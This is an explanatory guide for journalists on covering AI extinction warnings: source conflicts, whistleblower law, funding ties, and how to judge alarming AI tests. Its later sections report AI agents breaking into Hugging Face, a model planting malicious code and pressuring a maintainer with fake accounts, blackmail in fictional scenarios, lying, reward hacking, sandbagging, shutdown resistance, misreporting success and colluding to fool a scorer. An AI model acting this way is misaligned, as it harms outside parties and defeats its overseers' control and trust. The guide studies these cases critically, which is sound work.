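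People who leave may also have signed contracts that forbid them to criticise the company (non-disparagement agreements) or reveal its secrets (confidentiality agreements). In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

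Kokotajlo's refusal put his own money at risk, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. His case also shows why the silence of other former employees is hard to interpret. They may have thought the company was safe, or they may have wanted to keep their money. If a spokesperson says that few former staff have complained, a reporter can ask whether the others signed agreements not to criticize the company.

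An employee who says that a company hid an accident from regulators is disclosing wrongdoing. Documents or other witnesses can confirm it, and the employee's job is a good reason to take it seriously. But a prediction that superintelligence will probably kill everyone is a belief, even when it comes from an employee. Working at the company may have taught the employee how fast the technology is improving or how managers respond to bad news, but nobody has inside knowledge of what a superintelligence would do. Many insiders make both kinds of claim in one interview, and a reporter should distinguish them in the story.

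Someone bound only by a confidentiality agreement may be free to say that they are frightened but not why. A reporter who gets a vague answer should ask whether the evidence is confidential or doesn't exist.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report wrongdoing to officials. California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, goes further than most. According to the text on FindLaw, a company that develops the most advanced models may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the law does not list journalists.

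The law's definitions are narrow. A covered employee is one whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

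The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that any employee, covered or not, can report breaches of the law to the authorities, including a large developer's materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Contractors get no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangers. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial sum for a large developer. A lawsuit is more of a threat, because once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

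The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect contractors and former employees as well, and has no 50-person threshold. It covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the employer, but again not to the press. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass and improve it.

An employee who calls a reporter may therefore have less protection than one who calls the attorney general. Many sources won't know this, so a reporter should suggest they speak to a lawyer before handing over anything, even if it means delaying the story by a week.

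### Reporting the OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. On October 1, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

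The three published a four-page letter on October 8, and OpenAI replied the next day. Here is what each side has said in public.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information; it was not about raising safety concerns | Korbak was told it was the way he communicated with METR; Balesni believes it was for putting safety before the company's near-term interests | The dismissal records, and the policies as they stood at the time |
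| Did they share too much with outsiders? | There was a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond one outside evaluator | Working with outsiders was part of their jobs, and Balesni removed sensitive details first | Messages to managers; METR's account of what it received |
| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | No detailed public answer | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and owned up within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake | The request to IT; the executive's account |

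Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. OpenAI needs its staff to keep secrets and the public to trust its safety work. The researchers need new jobs and may want to sue. They also have a cause to promote. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reporting, all three had posted in September, either urging AI companies to pace their development or highlighting safety concerns. METR could say what it received, but it isn't neutral either, because it depends on AI companies for access to their models.

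The two accounts may be compatible. Talking to METR could have been Korbak's job, as he says, and he could still have told METR something that a policy forbade. The researchers wrote that internal policies on the incident "were being developed in real time", which makes an honest misunderstanding more likely and would make a dismissal harsher.

The dismissals came within weeks of the posts, which suggests a connection but does not show that the posts were the reason. A reporter can check whether other employees posted similar things and kept their jobs, and whether OpenAI has dismissed people for the same breach who had never spoken about safety. OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken. Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss dismissals, but a company that declines to give details cannot expect reporters to treat its accusation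 as established.

Small choices of wording can decide a dispute for readers. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) attributes the firings to a disagreement about risk, an explanation OpenAI denies. The article itself gives both accounts. *Fortune*'s headline on Forlini's article described the three as "involved in the Hugging Face hack investigation", but the article says this of only two of them. "OpenAI fires researchers for leaking" would favour OpenAI just as unfairly. A fair sentence might be "OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny."

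Whoever is right, the dispute is about how OpenAI treats its staff and outside auditors. It matters to readers who rely on those people to report problems, but it is not evidence about how likely extinction is.

### Who pays for the campaigns

Campaign groups depend on donations, and a frightening message may bring in more of them. Groups that warn about superintelligence also pay to spread their message. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that everything on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science programme SciShow got 1.8 million.

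The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects by online creators and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their work in that time was about AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe.

These payments don't make the videos false, but a reporter who cites a viral video as a sign of growing public fear should first find out whether somebody paid for its audience. A sponsored video also doesn't show what its presenter thinks. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, and that he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of opinions.

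The same newspaper reports that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. These committees call the campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has started another. Journalists should ask creators who post cheerful videos about American AI, as well as those who post frightening ones, whether anyone paid for the videos and, if so, whether the payer approved the script.

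The accusation about Anthropic has some basis in the donor lists. Two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. That could give them a financial interest in rules that suit the company, or people who worried about AI may simply have invested in the company that seemed to take the danger most seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the ties have a different effect, and said that many people in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt them. Reporters should ask the donors whether they still hold the shares and who would get the profit, then compare the policies their grantees support with those Anthropic wants.

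Public records are often incomplete or out of date. Super PACs have to name their donors, but some of the nonprofits that work with them do not. American charities publish tax returns, often long after the money has moved. When the *Washington Examiner* looked for one of the Future of Life Institute's gifts in autumn 2025, the institute's latest return only ran to the end of 2023. It is quicker for a journalist to ask a group for its five largest funders, and worth reporting if the group refuses.

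### Academics and sceptics

Many professors are more independent than campaigners, but a professor may have a grant from a foundation that cares about extinction, a consulting contract with an AI company, or a book to sell. Writers on both sides of this argument have an interest in selling books. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky sell one that predicts disaster, and an essay in the online magazine Freethink arguing against people who make such predictions is drawn from its author's forthcoming book.

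Critics who work on AI's present harms compete with campaigners who warn of extinction for legislators' attention. Merve Hickok, who heads a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into the opposing camps had polarised the field, when civil rights needed more attention. She may well be right, and her organisation would also benefit if policymakers agreed with her. This interest is ordinary, and reporters need only a clause describing what the organisation does to disclose it.

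Prior commitments can influence people more than money does. A researcher who has told audiences for fifteen years that AI will kill everyone, or that the idea is ridiculous, would find it embarrassing to change sides. Reporters can look up what the person said five years ago and ask what they now think they got wrong. Someone who has publicly changed their mind has shown that evidence can persuade them, though they may still be wrong.

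### Whether a shared ideology matters

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once held many of these ideas and now attacks them, argues that many people who warn about extinction share an ideology that reporters overlook. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes a similar case and names two overlapping movements. Rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's writings and the online forum LessWrong, try to improve their reasoning. Effective altruists try to direct money where it will do the most good, and many concluded that even a small chance of extinction justified spending a great deal. According to the essay, Moskovitz, Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried funded hundreds of organisations devoted to the danger. It recommends that reporters ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who funds that person's work.

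It is fair to ask who funds experts and where they learned their views, because the answers can change how much a story proves. Suppose a reporter quotes five experts who all fear extinction. If they reached that view separately, their agreement means something. If all five learned the argument on the same forum and work for groups with the same main donor, the reporter may have little more than one independent opinion. The same goes for five sceptics who work for one company or belong to one academic circle.

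The usual reply, which is correct, is that a person's community cannot refute their argument any more than a company's profit motive can. The argument is also older than either movement. Some people may have joined because they were already convinced that AI could kill everyone and wanted to work on the problem. Freethink's essay is weakest where it tries to avoid the argument itself. It calls Yudkowsky's scenarios "riddled with holes" without identifying any, then says that their validity hardly matters.

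The people who warn about AI and the people who build it also overlap in ideology. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasted in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. A reporter who mentions the movement only when quoting campaigners would leave out much of its influence.

A source's affiliations belong in a story when they help readers assess the claim, as in "works for a group whose largest donor also invested in Anthropic". Labels such as "doomer" and "effective altruist", used without explanation, mostly encourage readers to dislike the person described.

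### The newsroom's own money

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career journalists in newsrooms and pays them. One of Tarbell's funders was the Future of Life Institute, which was among the groups in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

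The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists Tarbell's other funders as the EA Infrastructure Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, which is Moskovitz's foundation and the largest donor. (Open Philanthropy is now Coefficient Giving.) The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Tarbell had seven fellows in 2024 and sixteen in 2025. Its director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separates the funding from the journalism and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media also said the newsrooms' own editors supervised the fellows.

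The *Examiner* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. This proves little without a comparison, because other AI reporters write about those subjects too. The review also counted stories about deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use, which also concern people who don't fear extinction. A better test would compare the fellows with colleagues on the same beat at the same outlets.

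A firewall can stop a donor from dictating a story, but the donor's money still puts more reporters on the subject the donor cares about. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced large layoffs. Tani thinks editors should hesitate before accepting journalists paid by an outside group with an ideological point of view, but acknowledges that the fellows have produced real scoops. Tani's article discloses that Semafor, where Tani works, briefly hosted a fellow.

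NBC should have disclosed the connection when it published the story. The omission gave OpenAI a legitimate complaint and a distraction from the story. According to Tani, OpenAI was not objecting to the story's facts.

AI companies give newsrooms far more money than Tarbell's fellows cost. According to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, OpenAI gave the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms, $5 million plus $5 million in technology credits in 2023. It has now promised another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, over two years. It also supports a programme at several city newspapers, including *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, and has paid for Axios to open in new cities. It licenses articles from some publishers, while other publishers, including *The New York Times* and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital, are suing it for copyright infringement.

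A publisher that licenses its content to OpenAI benefits if the company prospers, and one that is suing it may benefit if the public comes to see it as reckless. Few reporters will feel direct pressure from either interest, but readers can't judge that unless they know about the deal or lawsuit. Axios ends its article by disclosing that OpenAI has access to some of its archive, helps fund its local expansion and supplies it with AI tools. This disclosure is a good model because it shows readers what each side gets. The *Inquirer*'s article on campaigners mentions *The Washington Post*'s content partnership with OpenAI, but not the *Inquirer*'s own place in the OpenAI programme. A newspaper that publishes someone else's story should add its own disclosures.

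Newsrooms also gain readers from fear, an interest that no disclosure line covers. Freethink reports that a *Guardian* article on AI's worst cases had five times as many readers as its companion on the best cases. Online creator Drew Spartz saw a similar effect with a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video did badly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a word he based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It went on to reach 10 million views. An editor choosing between two accurate headlines should notice when they are favouring the more alarming one because it will attract more readers.

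### A disclosure procedure

Reporters can put these questions to every source, however alarmed or calm, before the interview starts.

- Who pays you, and who are your organisation's largest funders?
- Do you or your close family hold shares or options in any AI company?
- Have you signed anything that limits what you can say about a company?
- Do you have a book, a consulting contract, a start-up or a lawsuit that this story could affect?
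- Have you campaigned, lobbied or taken money to post about this subject?

Some agreements forbid the people who sign them from mentioning that they exist, so a source asked about contracts may reply, "I can't answer that." This reply is not an admission, but a reporter should remember it if the source seems to be holding back.

A reporter should print whatever a reasonable reader would want to know before deciding how far to trust a quotation, and put it beside the quotation instead of at the foot of the page. Suppose Dana Ruiz used to test models at the fictional Larkfield AI. Readers learn almost nothing from "Ruiz, an AI safety expert". With a few more words, the reporter can disclose her conflicting interests: "Ruiz, who left Larkfield in March, still owns shares in it and now works for a group that wants stricter rules". The newsroom should disclose its own ties in the same way, naming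 the company and what it provides.

A conflict of interest rarely rules a source out altogether, but more often limits the role they can play. A consultant on Larkfield's payroll can explain Larkfield's position, but cannot be the independent expert who assesses its safety tests. Someone in a legal dispute with the company can describe what happened to them, but the reporter needs a document or another witness before stating it as fact. Reporters should drop sources who refuse to say who is paying them to speak, or who lie about it.

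Reporters should not cover a company in which they hold shares. If an outside group pays a reporter's salary, the editor should assign stories about that group and its funders to another reporter. If a funder is only one of several organisations in a story, as in the NBC case, it should be enough to disclose the funding prominently on the first day and have an editor check the evidence independently.

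## How to read an alarming test result or incident

People who warn about superintelligence often point to something an AI system has already done, such as blackmailing a manager or breaking into another company's computers. Some of these events happened in evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Others were accidents. Eight questions help with both, and they save most time in this order:

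1. Did it happen?
2. Who ran the test, or who is describing the incident?
3. Was it a simulation or the real world?
4. What had people told the model to do, and what had they permitted?
5. How many runs were there, and in how many did it happen?
6. What did the researchers compare it with?
7. Did they measure what the model can do, or what it tends to do?
8. Has anyone else reproduced it?

### Did it happen?

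In 2023 several mainstream news outlets reported that an AI-powered drone had killed its operator in a simulated US Air Force test. They relied on a blog post that claimed to have confirmation from the Air Force's chief of AI. According to Fast Company Middle East's *POV*, nobody died and the simulation never took place. An Air Force staffer had been describing a "thought experiment".

Even reporters who wrote "simulated" were wrong, because there was no simulation. Asking how many times the drone attacked its operator, or what orders it had, would only have produced more details about an imaginary event. They could have found this out sooner by asking the Air Force when the test took place and which unit ran it. Fast Company Middle East blames tired reporters who felt they had to publish fast.

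Collections of complaints need the same check. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts and labels them "Reports, not verified events". An AI classifier sorted them and rated 121 as severe. A reporter can use the collection to find people to interview, but shouldn't write that AI agents misbehaved 3,607 times until somebody has verified the reports.

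### Setting, instructions and numbers

The organisation that ran a test usually holds the only full record of it. A reporter should ask about the organisation's interests and find out whether anyone outside it has seen the transcripts, which show everything the model wrote and did.

Simulations let researchers repeat a scenario as often as they like without hurting anyone outside, but a model may behave differently when there are signs of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was careful about this problem in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI used other AI models to simulate the whole setting and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorised targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The words "in simulations" in the title matter, but a news editor short of space would be tempted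 to cut them.

A model's instructions can change what a result means. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 told the worker that it was blind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) adds two facts that retellings often leave out. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and the researcher did the web browsing because GPT-4 couldn't. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much they encouraged GPT-4 to lie. GPT-4 did produce the lie, which was worth reporting in 2023, but it did not come up with the plan alone.

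A count of incidents means little without the number of chances for one to occur. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked real systems, and found four. When it recreated the worst of them as a simulation, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Neither figure is the rate at which Claude attacks people, because most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do so and the simulation was designed to provide one.

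Records of ordinary use give a better idea of what customers will encounter. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Because Zhang also counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, these are true rates for that set of sessions. Rates can't be calculated from the 3,607 complaints alone.

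Researchers also need something to compare a result with. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents to find out whether they pick up cheating from one another. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to go looking for a striking result afterwards. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no one cheat. Seeing the cheat accepted therefore raised the rate by 38 percentage points.

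Repeating a study often changes the size of the result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits of AI models on cybersecurity tasks. One found cheating in 0.3% of logs and the other in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis's audit of 22 models found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The three audits used different denominators and different sets of models, so they don't strictly contradict one another. But a reporter who had seen only the first audit would have described cheating as rare.

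### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when people set it up and ask it to. Propensity is how often it does something in given conditions without being asked. Summerfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with shutdown. One model may try to stop researchers from switching it off but not know how, while another may be able to stop them but never try unless told to.

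Many false alarms come from confusing what a model does when told to with what it does without being told. In one experiment on "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. This shows that a developer or customer could make a model appear less capable than it is, but not that models do this on their own. Summerfield and colleagues note that we would expect this result if models usually follow instructions.

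Confusing propensity with capability can also reassure people wrongly. If a model tries to do something harmful and fails, that is poor evidence that it is safe, because it had the propensity to cause harm and lacked the capability, which the next version may have.

A model's tendency to misbehave also depends on the conditions. When Kouremetis gave models the sternest of several warnings against cheating, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after at least one of the warnings. A journalist who writes that a model "cheats a third of the time" should also report what the model had been told.

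### Stanford's three questions

A well-run test can still fail to support the claim someone makes about it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, recommends asking what exactly is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

A test result can be used to support a claim about a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or about a construct, which is an abstract quality such as intelligence. High marks in arithmetic are good evidence that a model can replace a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent. Most alarming words about AI, including "deceptive", "power-seeking" and "rogue", refer to constructs.

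Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so difficult that experts with doctorates get 65% right. Some developers have taken a high score as proof of graduate-level scientific reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues find that it mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The claim that a model can answer specialised questions across the sciences needs more evidence, such as results on medicine and engineering questions that ask for a written answer. A high GPQA score gives little support to the claim that a model can reason in general.

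Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test, so a test can be valid for one claim but not another. The guide lists five types of validity. It mainly addresses companies' boasts, but its method also covers claims about risk. The right-hand column applies the method to a test of whether AI agents cheat.

| Validity | General question | Applied to a cheating test |
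|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Does it include the sorts of work people really give to agents? |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with an established standard? | Do the models that cheat most in the test also cheat most in audits of real use? |
| Construct | Does it measure what it is meant to measure? | Does it count honest mistakes as cheating? |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Would the agents do the same with other instructions, or with more at stake? |
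| Consequential | What happens when people act on the results? | Will a company that sees a low score stop checking its agents' work? |

Reporters seldom have time to check all five. Checking construct and external validity catches the most exaggeration, because headline writers tend to present a narrow measurement as a character trait and then assume the trait will appear everywhere.

### Anthropic's blackmail scenarios

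In 2025 Anthropic had AI models act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave them an objective to pursue for the company. Each model then came across emails showing that an employee who might block the objective was having an affair with a colleague. Models from several companies threatened to expose him. Anthropic reported that its own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version of the test.

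The employee, the emails and the affair were fictional, and nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, but the scenario did a lot to steer them towards it. According to Summerfield and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The 96% rate therefore reflects those conditions as well as the model. Researchers could investigate what pushed the models towards blackmail by testing versions in which the model could also complain to a manager, or in which the emails contained nothing embarrassing.

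The experiment shows that these models could recognise compromising information and use it as a threat without being told to, which matters to any company that lets an AI agent read its email. The evidence supports the headline "AI models turned to blackmail in a fictional test that gave them few alternatives", but not "AI will blackmail you to avoid being switched off", which uses a result from an invented office to predict what will happen to the reader.

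### AISI's test and the real software project

In July 2026 AISI gave several AI models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. On July 28 AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers. Some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise.

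In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained it into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI (2026) concluded in October that the attempt caused no real-world harm but was still serious.

Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the rate for Mythos 5 alone at nine runs out of 43, or 21%. If those 43 are among the 122, the other six models went out of scope in only one of their 79 runs. The headline "AI models attack real people in 8% of tests"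 would therefore overstate the rate for most of the models and understate it for Mythos 5.

AISI was testing what Mythos 5 could do, and learned by accident something about what it tends to do. Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to attack an outside project, but AISI had given it the internet connection and removed the filters. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that, at least to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". A story that leaves out these conditions makes the behaviour look more likely in ordinary use than the test can show.

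Whether Mythos 5 treated its targets as real is harder to establish. In August, AISI said it could not yet be certain (Constellation Research, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then re-ran the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies, which counts against treating the episode as unique to Mythos 5.

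Newer models attacked less often in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. Until that is resolved, reporting the test result is more accurate than calling the newer models safer.

Several published headlines were misleading in different ways. *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (Tech Times UK, 2026) implies that the model was capable of mercy. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) would have been accurate with "risk of" before "real-world harm", because AISI found no actual harm. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) played the incident down with the words "in the lab", because the maintainer was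 outside the lab.

The evidence supports the headline "AI model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during UK government test" but not "Rogue AI escapes British lab", because AISI had connected the model to the internet on purpose.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face did far more damage than the attempt in AISI's test. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by AI agents between July 9 and July 13. Each action is one step by an agent, not a separate attack.

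The first public account of the break-in, which Hugging Face published on July 16, was incomplete because the company knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose it was. It wrote, as quoted by Cyber Daily, that the attack matched "the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting". A reporter might easily have assumed that criminals or a foreign government were behind it. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had been taking part in a security evaluation. Hugging Face's records and OpenAI's admission together are stronger evidence that the break-in happened than either would be alone.

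OpenAI had reduced its models' usual refusals for the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an internal research model carried out most of the breach. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the evaluation's automatic scorer. On that account, the agents were trying to get a good score in an absurdly destructive way, which is different from deciding to attack a company for purposes of their own.

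The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some stores of source code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that the company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Dubach warns that findings like this one do not show that the agents lacked the access to make changes, or that they looked at nothing else. Reporters should write "found no sign of" and not shorten it to "did not".

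OpenAI's conduct is part of the story. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* cites a Reuters investigation whose sources said that OpenAI did not notice the break-in for a week. On July 23, about a month before OpenAI published its technical report, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and cited the break-in as an example. It was fair to cite it as a case of AI agents getting beyond their operators' control for days. But nobody can estimate from the incident alone how often that will happen, because that requires knowing how many tests ran without a problem.

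The claim "OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security test" is well supported, but "AI breaks out of OpenAI in bid for freedom" adds a motive for which there is no evidence.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety and security, launched a public tracker of its results on December 1, 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the figure as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, including these:

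| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed the system in 62.8% "of scenarios". There were 25 scenarios, and 62.8% of 25 is 15.7, so the figure can't be a share of scenarios. The error matters because a model that cheats once in every scenario is very different from one that cheats every time in a few scenarios.

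Gray Swan ran each variant only five times, so the figures are uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck, but OpenAI's Astra beating its Sol by 0.3 points isn't enough to support a story.

"Cheating" also covers more here than most readers would guess. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Many people would call that careless. An article should give an example so that readers can decide for themselves what to call it.

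Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and readers of a ranking with OpenAI at the top would want to know that. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the questions are fair.

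Other tests of cheating give some support to the general finding. In July, AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported the result under the headline *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, which is true but doesn't say how often the models cheated. The headline would be the same whether each model cheated once or constantly, and Gray Swan's results show why the rate is more interesting.

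The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes a claim about higher stakes, which Gray Swan's cheating test did not measure. The claim has some support from other research. Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. A reporter who wants to make the connection should cite that research.

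A fair headline for this case would be "AI agents' cheating rates range from under 1% to 63% in new safety tests". "Google's AI cheats most of the time" would be unfair because another Google model cheated in 8% of runs.

### What chimpanzees have to do with it

In the 1960s and 1970s several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, but he also recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Terrace suspected that the apes had just learned to keep signing until they got a treat, and funding for the research collapsed.

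Summerfield and colleagues, who all worked at AISI, argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, is repeating these mistakes. They say that much of the evidence consists of striking anecdotes and that many experiments have no proper comparison. They also say that researchers rarely define in advance what would count as scheming, describe results in words that assume human intentions, and may see what they expect to see if they already fear AI. They want better evidence because they think the danger may be real.

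In one of their examples, researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert, then let it learn that another is better, and nobody is frightened when it wavers between the two. They argue that some well-known experiments on resisting shutdown have the same structure, with two conflicting instructions and a more sinister story added. Reporters can check whether a result would still be alarming without the story around it. If it wouldn't, the headline should mention the story.

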